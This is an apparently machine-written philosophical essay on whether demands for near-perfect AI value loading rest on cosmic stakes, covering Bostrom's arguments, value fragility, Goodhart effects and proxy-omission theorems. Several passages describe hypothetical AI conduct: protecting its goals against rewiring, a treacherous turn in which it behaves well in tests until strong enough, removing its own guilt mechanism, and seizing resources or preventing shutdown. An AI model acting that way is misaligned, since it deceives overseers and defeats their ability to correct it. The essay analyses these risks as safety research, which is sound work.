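# Does the demand for near-perfect value loading rest on astronomical stakes?

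## Value loading, the cosmic endowment and three ways to judge an outcome

Value loading means getting an intended set of values into an artificial intelligence, so that the machine pursues them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), made it central to the question of how people could survive machines much smarter than themselves. Readers of his book, and of the writings by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on which he drew, can easily conclude that such a machine needs almost exactly the right values, and that roughly the right values would end in disaster.

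Bostrom also estimates that at least 10^58 human lives could still come into being if things go well. At that scale, even a tiny shortfall would be an enormous loss, so it is natural to suspect that the demand for near-perfect value loading rests on the number of lives at stake.

The suspicion matters because many people do not believe the estimated number of future lives, or believe it but deny that merely possible people have any claim on us. If the demand for exact values depends on the cosmic future, these people can reject the demand and might reasonably settle for an AI that treats the present population decently. But a slightly wrong AI might do terrible things to people now alive, in which case even those who dismiss the cosmic future would have reason to demand exact values.

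### Why so much depends on the machine's goals

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not count.

Much of Bostrom's argument depends on whether one such machine could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The lead need not be long. Suppose a project's AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival is six months behind, the leader finishes when the rival's AI is still three months from doing most of its own improvement. Gaps of about that size are fairly common. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth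 century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, Bostrom puts the gap between the leader and the runner-up at one to sixty months.

What a machine in that position would do depends on its final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already defended two theses about such goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. A superintelligence might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will still want many of the same means, such as their own survival and as many resources as they can get.

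They will also tend to protect the goals they have. An agent that wants sand counted can expect less counting if somebody rewires it to want something else, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom allows for exceptions, though a developer could hardly rely on them. For example, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would trade with it otherwise.

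Value loading is therefore hard to time, because a machine may be unable even to represent a human value while it is unintelligent, and may be able to resist correction once it is superintelligent.

Writing the values down is hard at any stage. No one can list every situation the machine might face, so the programmer needs a general rule. One candidate is a utility function, which assigns a value to each way the world could turn out and so lets the AI pick the action with the best expected result. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants the AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Other human notions, such as enjoyment or human nature, need defining too, and the definitions must eventually end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. For a superintelligence that will act on its own authority,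 Bostrom judges that writing out the complete goal by hand is "hopelessly out of reach". This is why he is interested in indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a process for finding the right values instead of a list, and in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's version of it.

None of this settles how exact the values must be, and Bostrom's wording is looser than the strict conclusion. Where he lays out the danger, he asks for final values whose realisation would bring with it "a satisfactory range of human values", which is some way short of perfection. In the same year, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) looked for less ideal fallbacks because the best solutions may be very difficult to implement. The demand for near-perfect values is therefore better treated as something his arguments might support than as a doctrine he states outright.

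### Existential catastrophe with everyone alive and well

Bostrom most wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, which happens when an existential risk comes true. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically destroy its potential for future desirable development".

An outcome can satisfy the clause about lost potential without hurting anyone. For example, a superintelligence might cure every disease, end poverty and leave the eight billion people now alive, and their descendants, to run the Earth as they please. But it might also have an unalterable desire to make paperclips, and convert everything beyond the solar system into them. Most people would be better off than they have ever been. Yet if humanity's potential includes settling other stars, nearly all of that potential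 would be permanently lost, and the definition would apply.

The term can also leave out disasters that are terrible for living people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that a similar definition Bostrom gave in 2002 set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Under that definition, a disaster that brings mass suffering to the whole planet, but from which humanity recovers, falls into a lesser class of "endurable" risks. One can reply that Bostrom wanted a term for irreversible losses and was entitled to coin one. But the objection does show that the term is a poor guide to how living people fare, since it covers the paperclip arrangement but may not cover a war that kills a billion people.

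Summaries can easily overlook lost potential. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline of the book's reasoning, equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilisation. Its argument runs from the machine's power, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis to an AI that takes over all the resources on Earth, and from there to human extinction. None of the premises is about the stars. This seems a fair account of the book's main alarm, and it gives every living person a reason to worry. But it leaves out lost potential, which might be most of the damage done by a superintelligence whose values are only slightly off.

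### How big the cosmic endowment is

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. His estimate begins with self-replicating space probes. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range, and probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20.

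Next he imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors and running computers on the power. A star like the Sun puts out around 10^26 watts, enough on his assumptions for 10^47 operations per second. About 10^20 stars would give 10^67 operations per second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is at least 10^85 operations.

To convert operations into lives, Bostrom supposes that the computers run emulations, software copies of human brains that live happily in virtual surroundings. One emulation needs about 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a century of experience. Dividing 10^85 operations by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives. For readers who doubt that software can live a life, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. If one star in ten has a planet that can house a billion people for a billion years, there is room for about 10^35 lives of a hundred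 years each.

The calculation assumes that no other civilisations exist. *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea that fast-expanding alien civilisations may already be on their way, in which case humanity's share would be much smaller. Another commenter suggests dividing the estimate by a thousand, which still leaves 10^55. A more fundamental objection in the same discussion is that a count of human-sized lives may be the wrong measure of how good the future is, because digital minds might be practically immortal, copyable at will, or so merged with one another that the individual is no longer what matters.

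Suppose an AI with slightly wrong values wastes 1% of the endowment. One per cent of 10^58 lives is 10^56 lives, roughly 10^46 times the number of people alive today. Wasting only about one part in 10^48 would lose as many lives as the entire present population. On the lower estimate of 10^35, which counts only lives in bodies, a 1% loss is still 10^33 lives, around 10^23 times the present population.

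Arguing about the exponent is therefore mostly wasted effort, because the disagreement that matters is over how much weight to give possible people. Every one of these figures is overwhelming if possible people count equally with actual ones, and irrelevant if they have no weight.

### Three standards and a test

There are three main standards for judging an outcome. Under the cosmic standard, we judge it by how much of all achievable value it attains, and we count every person who could ever exist. Under the long-run human standard, we count future generations, but only on an ordinary earthly scale, with no settlement of space. Under the present-lives standard, we count only the interests of people who are alive now. This is a form of what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody.

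| Standard | Whose lives count | Lives at stake | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic | everyone who could exist within reach of Earth | at least 10^58 | 10^56 |
| Long-run human | people alive now and later generations on Earth | about 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Present-lives | people alive now | about 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^7 |

The middle row applies Bostrom's assumption for a single habitable planet, a billion people for a billion years, to the Earth alone. That assumption is generous, but even with a million years instead of a billion, the total is 10^13 lives, and 1% of it is 10^11, about twelve times the present population. So a person can dismiss space settlement entirely and still think that losing a small percentage is a very large loss, provided the loss repeats in every generation.

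The bottom row also needs care, because losing 1% of what present lives are worth could mean eighty million deaths, or it could mean that everybody's life goes 1% worse than it might have. Most people would surely accept slightly worse lives in return for a cure for cancer, but not eighty million deaths. The present-lives standard doesn't justify selfishness or short-term thinking, since living people care what happens to their grandchildren, and a twenty-year-old with access to superintelligent medicine might have plans that run for centuries.

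The standards can lead to opposite judgments in a variant of the paperclip story. Here the AI does not expand into space, but it makes life so absorbing that people lose all interest in having children, and humanity dies out contentedly. This may be a splendid result under the present-lives standard, but it is close to the worst possible under the long-run human standard. Bostrom knew that the choice of standard can change the advice. A section of *Superintelligence* is titled "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", and he returned to that perspective in a 2026 paper.

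We can test whether an argument about AI depends on cosmic stakes by keeping its factual premises fixed, changing only the standard for judging outcomes, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Bostrom's conclusion that we shouldn't build a superintelligence with an arbitrary final goal still follows. Such a machine would have reason to acquire resources without limit. Human bodies contain usable atoms, and people depend on land and energy that the machine could put to other uses, so humanity could quickly become extinct. That would kill the eight billion people in the bottom row, which anyone can object to without holding a view about galaxies.

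Keeping the facts fixed is difficult because Bostrom uses the cosmos both to measure what humanity might lose and to predict how machines would behave. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather matter from far away, both to build computers that could plan better uses of the planet and to fortify it against attack. Someone who gives no weight to distant future people can ignore the loss but still has to consider the prediction, since human indifference to the galaxies would not make an AI indifferent to them.

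*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the book's sixth chapter, quotes a factual objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis suggests it may be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule the world. If Davis is right, a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely, and the demand for exact values weakens under all three standards. His objection may be a good one, but it does not bear on whether the demand needs cosmic stakes.

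### Two meanings of "small error"

An error can be small in the description of the goal, as when the programmers leave out one value among dozens or give one slightly too much weight. It can also be small in the outcome, so that the world turns out nearly as good as it would have been with perfect values. People switch between these meanings without noticing, including in much of the argument about precision.

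Bostrom gives an example of how far an AI's stated goal can be from what its programmers intended. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. If the programmers add a clause forbidding direct interference with those muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The new goal is closer to what the programmers had in mind, but the outcome is no better. Soares makes the general point in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and the formal specification may be a poor fit for what people intended.

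In his history of the field, Bostrom contrasts the "brittleness" of classical AI programs, which typically produced complete nonsense after a single slightly mistaken assumption, with the "graceful degradation" of neural networks, which usually lose only a little performance when slightly damaged. But this contrast concerns competence, and a network that copes well with damage could still very ably pursue a subtly wrong goal.

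A large error in an AI's values can also cause only a small loss, depending on the standard used to judge the outcome. The AI that respects life on Earth and turns everything else into paperclips has badly wrong values about almost the whole of the reachable universe. The loss from this error is almost nothing by the present-lives standard and nearly total by the cosmic standard.

That leaves two arguments for near-perfect values. The first rests on value fragility, the factual claim that little of what we care about survives when a powerful machine optimises very hard for slightly different values. The second rests on the value judgement that an outcome 99% as good as the best possible is intolerable because it still forfeits 10^56 lives. People who reject the cosmic standard can dismiss the second argument, but they still need a separate objection to the first.

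## The claim that human value is fragile

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky's claim allows that a future without people like us could be good. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will not come about by accident. Humans value variety and discovery, and if whatever controls the future does not value them too, nothing will be working to produce them.

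### Futures with one value missing

The essay describes three minds, each with nearly all of human value but one thing left out. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it may feel that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third has everything except a concern for subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this mind is possible.

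In "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but he immediately adds that not every blow would do this. He claims that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would ruin everything else. This is much weaker than the claim that any error would ruin everything.

Yudkowsky restated the case at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, in a paper whose title roughly states its thesis, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The proceedings contain a six-page version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, one commenter objected to the boredom example, saying that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom when they are exploring a mostly unexplored space of options. Someone replied that this was like saying that efficient optimisers feel hunger if they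 need to eat to live.

The reply seems right. A mind that wants the best experience has a reason to try new ones only until it is confident it has found the best. People would still get bored after that, because they want some novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to give us this trait and most possible minds would lack it.

The thesis is about how valuable the future would be and doesn't directly address whether people would be killed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says the feared outcome need not involve any attempt at evil and might be "just a dull, boring loss". Yudkowsky also expects a badly built superintelligence to kill people, but that expectation depends on the argument about resources and self-protection in the previous section. Someone could accept that argument while thinking value is robust. They could also think value is fragile and still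 expect the superintelligence to leave people alive today unharmed.

His argument doesn't depend on cosmic scale, though he describes minds repeating themselves to the farthest reaches of the universe they can affect. A machine that controlled only the Earth could fill it with one repeated experience, and the result would be just as monotonous.

### Complexity, reflection and other people's values

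People often confuse the fragility of value with the complexity of value, the claim that no short description captures what humans care about. *Complexity of value*, an article on LessWrong, illustrates this claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list has many items that do not seem to reduce to one another, and according to the article, nobody could encode it in a page of Python code.

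Complexity does not imply fragility. It takes millions of numbers to describe a photograph, but we can change a few hundred of them without anybody noticing. A telephone number is much simpler, yet if we get one digit wrong we reach a stranger. The complexity of human values is a reason to expect mistakes in describing them, but we need a separate argument to show that those mistakes will do serious harm.

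The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that readers tend to take from Yudkowsky the lesson that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to valueless or horrible outcomes. Yudkowsky sometimes encourages this broader reading. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI with the mutated version would fall off rapidly.

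In its general form, value fragility applies to any two agents. If A and B have slightly different values, a future optimised very hard for A's values will be worth little by B's. This works in both directions, so an AI whose values differ slightly from humans' would presumably see little value in a future optimised very hard for human values.

Value fragility is distinct from non-convergent reflection. Most people's values are unfinished, and they would revise them if they had more time, more information and fewer contradictions. Two people who start with slightly different values might converge as they do this, or they might move further apart. Non-convergent reflection is the claim that at least some difference would remain. Either claim could be true without the other. If only non-convergent reflection is true, people would go on disagreeing but could all live happily enough in one another's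 ideal worlds. If only value fragility is true, nearly everybody would arrive at the same values, and anyone who narrowly missed them would build a worthless future.

If both claims are true, they cause problems well beyond AI. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with living inside a machine that simulates a life. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends hold values that would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about many practical questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us can trust neither other people nor the person we will be next year.

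Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, if put in charge, would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either human values converge on reflection or value is less fragile than the slogan suggests. Convergence would be very convenient, but he points out that nobody has defended it much. The case of other people is therefore some evidence against the strictest form of value fragility, though only for someone who shares his optimism about them.

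The claim can also be made about a future controlled by a large number of agents, each with slightly different values and none with exactly yours. One argument for pessimism is that they would bargain, agree on a merged goal and then act like one agent that doesn't share your values. Another is that they would divide the universe and fill one part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins.

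If no agent has human values, competition between agents with different goals does not by itself protect those values. For example, agents who don't care about music won't produce it just because they disagree about other things. Many people feel that competition would help, perhaps because rivals would keep each other from going to extremes, but it is hard to say exactly how. It would help if one of the agents had human values, but that is a different case.

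### Why the optimisation has to be extreme

If a machine's values are nearly right, the options it ranks highest will usually be good ones as long as it chooses from an ordinary range. Its choices become less reliable when it can search through everything physically possible. Height helps at basketball, for example, so a coach who picked the tallest of twenty schoolchildren would probably do fairly well, but the same rule applied to everyone on record would pick a man who needed leg braces to walk.

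The closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith knows of is "extremal Goodhart". This is the version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody aims at it, that concerns extreme cases. Among familiar options, the right goal and the slightly wrong goal are correlated, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, and somewhere in that space the correlation breaks down. Once it has broken down completely, the highest possible score on the wrong goal is no evidence of a high or low score on the right one, so we should expect the outcome to be about as good as one picked at random. Since a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth roughly nothing, we should expect the optimised future to be worth roughly nothing too.

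Carlsmith acknowledges that this isn't airtight, because its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. A correlation can also weaken a lot before it disappears. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith cites, compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and end in opposite suburbs. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but their ideal universes have almost nothing in common. The comparison illustrates well how theories can diverge at the extremes, but it doesn't show that a theory almost identical to ours would diverge as far from ours.

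*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of optimisation with a small model in which an AI controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching, and there are four possible outcomes: both go straight on, one or the other turns unnecessarily, or both turn and crash. People value these outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.

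In one of the paper's models of optimisation, the AI multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(kg), where g is the value it assigns to that outcome and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 when k is zero and 0.49 when k is 1, so a weak optimiser with this terrible flaw does hardly any harm. The expected value falls to 0.26 when k is 10 and to 0.006 when k is 50, by which point a crash is almost certain. These differences come only from the AI's optimising power, since its values stay the same throughout.

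The usual example of a misaligned AI, a machine that wants paperclips, hides this dependence on power because the machine's values are completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces very little that people care about. The example also assumes that the machine wants only one kind of thing, values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, and cares about the distant future as much as about next week. Each of these traits makes the outcome worse, and a real AI might lack any of them.

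Suppose an AI trained to be "helpful, harmless and honest", a common summary of what developers want from an assistant, has a slightly wrong idea of honesty and regards tactful silence as a lie. In ordinary use it would be a little blunt. If it controlled the world, it might abolish privacy, or it might just be a little blunt with far more people. It isn't obvious how much optimisation would turn this flaw into a catastrophe, or whether any amount would.

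*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction in examining the argument that misaligned AIs will disempower humanity. It would not be surprising if AI agents turned out to be misaligned to some degree. But an argument for catastrophe depends on misalignment in a much stronger sense, so it requires separate evidence that developers will build and deploy machines that badly misaligned.

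### Slightly different in what way?

The researcher Katja Grace has asked how complex and how fragile human values are supposed to be. Carlsmith passes on one of her points, that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are rather specific. Deleting consciousness from a list of values greatly changes what somebody values, even though the edit to the list is small. Most slight differences between people are not like this. For example, two parents who both value their children's happiness and success may disagree about how much each matters.

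Grace also doubts that the argument tells us much about AI if no machine suddenly takes over. AI systems might instead gradually become a large part of the economy while people can still modify them, change their roles and build new ones. We would then need to know how strongly the flawed systems push us away from a good future, how quickly we can correct them, and whether the corrections will be thorough enough before AI makes most of the decisions.

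A defender of value fragility can reply that this changes the subject. Yudkowsky's thesis is about whatever ends up steering the future, and people who keep correcting their machines are still steering it. The reply is fair, but it shows that "Is value fragile?" has no answer until we say what we are disturbing, by how much, and what happens afterwards, because fragility is a measure of sensitivity. Someone who imagines a single all-powerful maximiser and someone who imagines a thousand closely supervised systems can agree entirely about human values and still give opposite answers.

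Whether value is fragile depends on how we measure the AI's error. Suppose we score every possible outcome from 0 to 1, and the AI's score for each one is within 0.01 of ours. By our scores, the outcome the AI scores highest can then be at most 0.02 worse than the one we score highest, because the AI can overrate the first by at most 0.01 and underrate the second by at most 0.01. Under this measure, value is not fragile, and even unlimited optimisation does no great harm.

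Suppose instead that the AI agrees with us about almost every outcome, but we have no guarantee about the rest. Cross and colleagues prove that this is not enough to rule out a catastrophe. Their simplest model has a finite number of possible outcomes, and training ensures that the AI's values differ from ours on no more than a certain fraction of them. If people regard no outcome as perfect, one disagreement is enough to allow a catastrophe, as with the railway. If they regard some outcomes as perfect, a catastrophe requires the AI to be wrong about all of those and at least one more, so the more outcomes people regard as perfect, the less accurate the AI needs to be.

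Their second model has a continuous range of outcomes. Training ensures that the AI's values rarely differ from ours by more than some small tolerance, where "rarely" can mean as small a probability as we like. Some catastrophic set of values always meets this condition. To build one, we take the human scores, find the worst outcome, and add a spike there that reaches the top of the scale but is so thin that random tests almost never hit it. A powerful optimiser will find the spike anyway, because it searches for the highest point.

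Under the strict definition of "catastrophic" used here, expected human value must fall to the lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit, whichever method of optimisation the AI uses and wherever it starts. But the theorems prove only that values with this effect exist. Cross and colleagues concede that a spike at the worst possible outcome is not very natural, and they expect the most natural products of strict training to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, we would need a probability for each set of values that training might produce. We could assume that simpler values are more likely, but then we could make the probability as large or as small as we please by choosing the language in which we measure simplicity.

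So far, only people who want a guarantee, rather than an estimate, have a reason to worry. A developer might hope for the better kind of guarantee, which covers every possible outcome, but one bad outcome that nobody thought to test is enough to break it.

### When the goal leaves something out

Yudkowsky's own examples are omissions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy, which is a stand-in goal that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps raising the proxy score indefinitely, getting as close as possible to the highest achievable score.

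If the world eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy.

That need not be terrible, since the lowest possible level of some things is quite tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is terrible. First, however low a level of welfare we name, pushing the world far enough in any direction must always lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under those conditions, pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually take welfare below the level we named. Diminishing returns are one common way of satisfying the first condition. As the robot accumulates what it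 pursues, each extra unit does people less good, while the things it gives up for that unit become more valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls until people are worse off than when they started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The early gains are one reason such a mistake could be hard to catch.

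The theorem assumes that the robot pursues one fixed goal without interruption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an improvement is guaranteed if the robot can keep the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people can update the proxy often enough and the robot does not waste resources.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the goal we intend and the goal a system ends up with is inevitable in all realistic settings. It concludes that general-purpose AI is therefore a candidate for the strong kind of Goodhart failure, and that we need to limit how hard such systems optimise. The claim that some gap is inevitable is easy to accept, since no training process is perfect. But the goal could omit something we value, or it could include everything and weight it slightly wrong, and the theorem about incomplete goals only covers omissions.

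Cross and colleagues report an objection along these lines from Neth (2026), who found the 2021 model insightful but limited in the proxies it covers. A proxy might be sensitive to every human value but cruder than the original. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that include everything people care about but trade those things off at different rates than people do.

The result is less alarming than before, but it isn't reassuring. An AI optimising a proxy like this always reaches the frontier, the set of outcomes where we can't have more of one good without giving up some of another. But almost any point on the frontier is optimal under some such proxy, including the point that people like least. For example, a restaurant's AI whose proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible, all of them awful.

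How bad a proxy of this kind can be depends on the shape of the frontier. If every point on the frontier is tolerable, the worst such proxy is tolerable too. Such a proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the frontier has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call possible but "not terribly natural".

### Dividing thirty units

A small calculation shows the difference between leaving a value out and giving it too little weight. In this example, there are three goods, a, b and c, and welfare is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each good has diminishing returns, because each doubling adds the same amount of welfare, about 0.69. If we have 30 units of resources to divide among the goods, the best division is 10 units each, which gives welfare of 3 × ln 10, or about 6.91.

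Now an AI divides the resources according to its own goal, which puts a weight of 47.5% on ln a, 47.5% on ln b and only 5% on ln c. It moves resources between the goods until the last unit spent on each adds the same amount to its goal. This happens when spending is proportional to the weights, so the division is 14.25, 14.25 and 1.5, and welfare is 5.72. A perfect AI could achieve the same welfare with about 20 units, so the error is as bad as losing a third of the resources.

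Losing a third is serious, but the error was large, since c should have had a weight of one third. If the AI had given c a weight of 30%, the division would have been 10.5, 10.5 and 9, with welfare of 6.90. That is equivalent to losing about a quarter of 1% of the resources. Near the best division, small mistakes in the weights reduce welfare very little.

If the goal omits c, the AI has no reason to leave any. Welfare is about −1.5 with a thousandth of a unit of c remaining and about −8.4 with a millionth, and it falls without limit as c approaches zero. This example meets the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem if we treat the logarithm of each good as the attribute.

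A superintelligence would presumably have far more than 30 units to work with. The table shows what happens when we multiply the resources by a million.

| Weight on c in the AI's goal | Division of 30 units | Welfare | Division of 30 million units | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third (correct) | 10, 10, 10 | 6.91 | 10 million of each | 48.35 |
| 5% | 14.25, 14.25, 1.5 | 5.72 | 14.25 million, 14.25 million, 1.5 million | 47.17 |
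| One in a million | about 15, about 15, 0.00003 | −5.00 | about 15 million, about 15 million, 30 | 36.45 |
| None | 15, 15, 0 | no lower limit | 15 million, 15 million, 0 | no lower limit |

The AI that gives c a weight of 5% now supplies 1.5 million units of it, 150,000 times as much as the perfect AI could supply before. It still wastes a third of what it has, since the wasted share doesn't change with scale, but people who remember the world of 30 units would have very little reason to complain.

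In the third row, the AI gives c one millionth of the weight, which makes it about as misaligned as it could be without ignoring c completely. The result is a disaster in the small world, but the large world has 30 units of c, three times as much as the best possible small world. The AI still fails to achieve most of the possible value, because a perfect AI could produce the same welfare with 2% of the resources. Even so, it makes everybody vastly better off than anyone in the small world could have been.

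A future can therefore lose almost all of the achievable value and still be very good for the people in it. The third AI is a catastrophe under the cosmic standard, but it may be a triumph under the present-lives standard, because living people compare their lives with the lives they had before. Yudkowsky's thesis, that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, does not separate losing most of the achievable value from ending up badly off.

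The omitted good, c, by contrast, stays at zero whether there are 30 units of resources or 30 million. If people need c to live, its absence is as bad for the present population as for any future one, and the argument does not need astronomical stakes.

The harm from the omission depends on whether the other goods can make up for it. If welfare were the sum of the square roots of a, b and c, then omitting c would cut it from 9.49 to 7.75, a noticeable but tolerable loss of 18%. Consciousness, Yudkowsky's strongest example, is clearly irreplaceable, since no amount of art or discovery makes up for there being nobody to enjoy it. It is much less clear how many of our other values are irreplaceable, and opera, for example, probably isn't.

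The favorable rows of the table also depend on the AI itself having diminishing returns. Suppose instead that it adds up the goods, with the same weights of 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%. A unit of c is then always worth less to it than a unit of a, however many units of a it already has. It will produce no c, whether it has 30 units or 30 million, so people who depend on c will be no better off than if its programmers had forgotten c.

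## How a small error in an AI's goals could harm people alive today

Dividing up the units assumed an AI that already controlled all the resources. An argument that a flawed AI endangers people alive today also has to explain how it gets control and why it wouldn't spare them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build an AI whose final goals differ somewhat from what they intended.
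2. The AI becomes powerful enough to reshape the world, and it pushes hard for what it wants.
3. What it wants conflicts with what people need. It has a use for their land, energy or atoms, or it wants to make sure that nobody can switch it off.
4. Nothing else in its goals gives it enough reason to hold back, and nobody can stop it.
5. People die, or survive in a condition they would hate.

None of these steps depends on future generations or distant galaxies.

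People who care only about the present population can still ask how large an error in an AI's goals must be to harm anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are wrong, so it satisfies the first step, but it has no obvious reason to hurt anybody. The paper describes two flaws that would be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it recognizes the harm but values something else so much that it judges the harm worthwhile. Neither flaw is a small difference in values, though a small mistake in training might conceivably produce either.

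### Why testing might not reveal the error

Developers might not notice a bad goal while the AI is still weak enough to correct. Bostrom explains why in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can only do this by answering questions well, being charming and earning money, so the sponsor grows happier as the AI improves. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If nobody can stop it by then, it implants them. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it is stronger.

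Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The AI's goal stays the same throughout and its early good behaviour is sincere, but it behaves differently later because it has more options. An AI that already knows its goals are unwelcome has an additional reason to behave well in tests, because developers will then release it.

Some AI projects fail harmlessly, for example by running out of money. Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" if it involves an existential catastrophe. A malignant failure can happen at most once, because it leaves no chance to try again, and only a project that got a great many things right could build a machine capable of it. According to a commentary on the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, even a minor error in such a machine's goals makes a malignant failure possible. Bostrom's examples support this claim, but not the stronger claim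 that every minor error would be fatal.

### Perverse instantiation

In perverse instantiation, the AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates what the programmers meant. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. If the programmers decided that smiles were the wrong target and told the AI to make people happy, it could put electrodes in everybody's brain. Or it could copy their minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it forever. Bostrom also considers giving the AI a conscience, in the form of a goal to avoid feeling guilty, but the AI then removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

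The paralysed faces are plainly a disaster for living people, but the endless minute of ecstasy is a harder case. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well should welcome it, provided the copies really are the people they were copied from. Most of us would think we had lost nearly everything we cared about. This disagreement is about what is good for a person, and it would remain even if there were only one person in the universe. So even under the present-lives standard, an AI that takes charge of people's welfare needs a fairly accurate idea of what welfare is.

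A superintelligence might know what its programmers meant, as Bostrom accepts, and still not do it, because its final goal is to make us happy and it has no separate desire to follow their intentions. Knowing those intentions is useful to it mainly because it can pretend to share them until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

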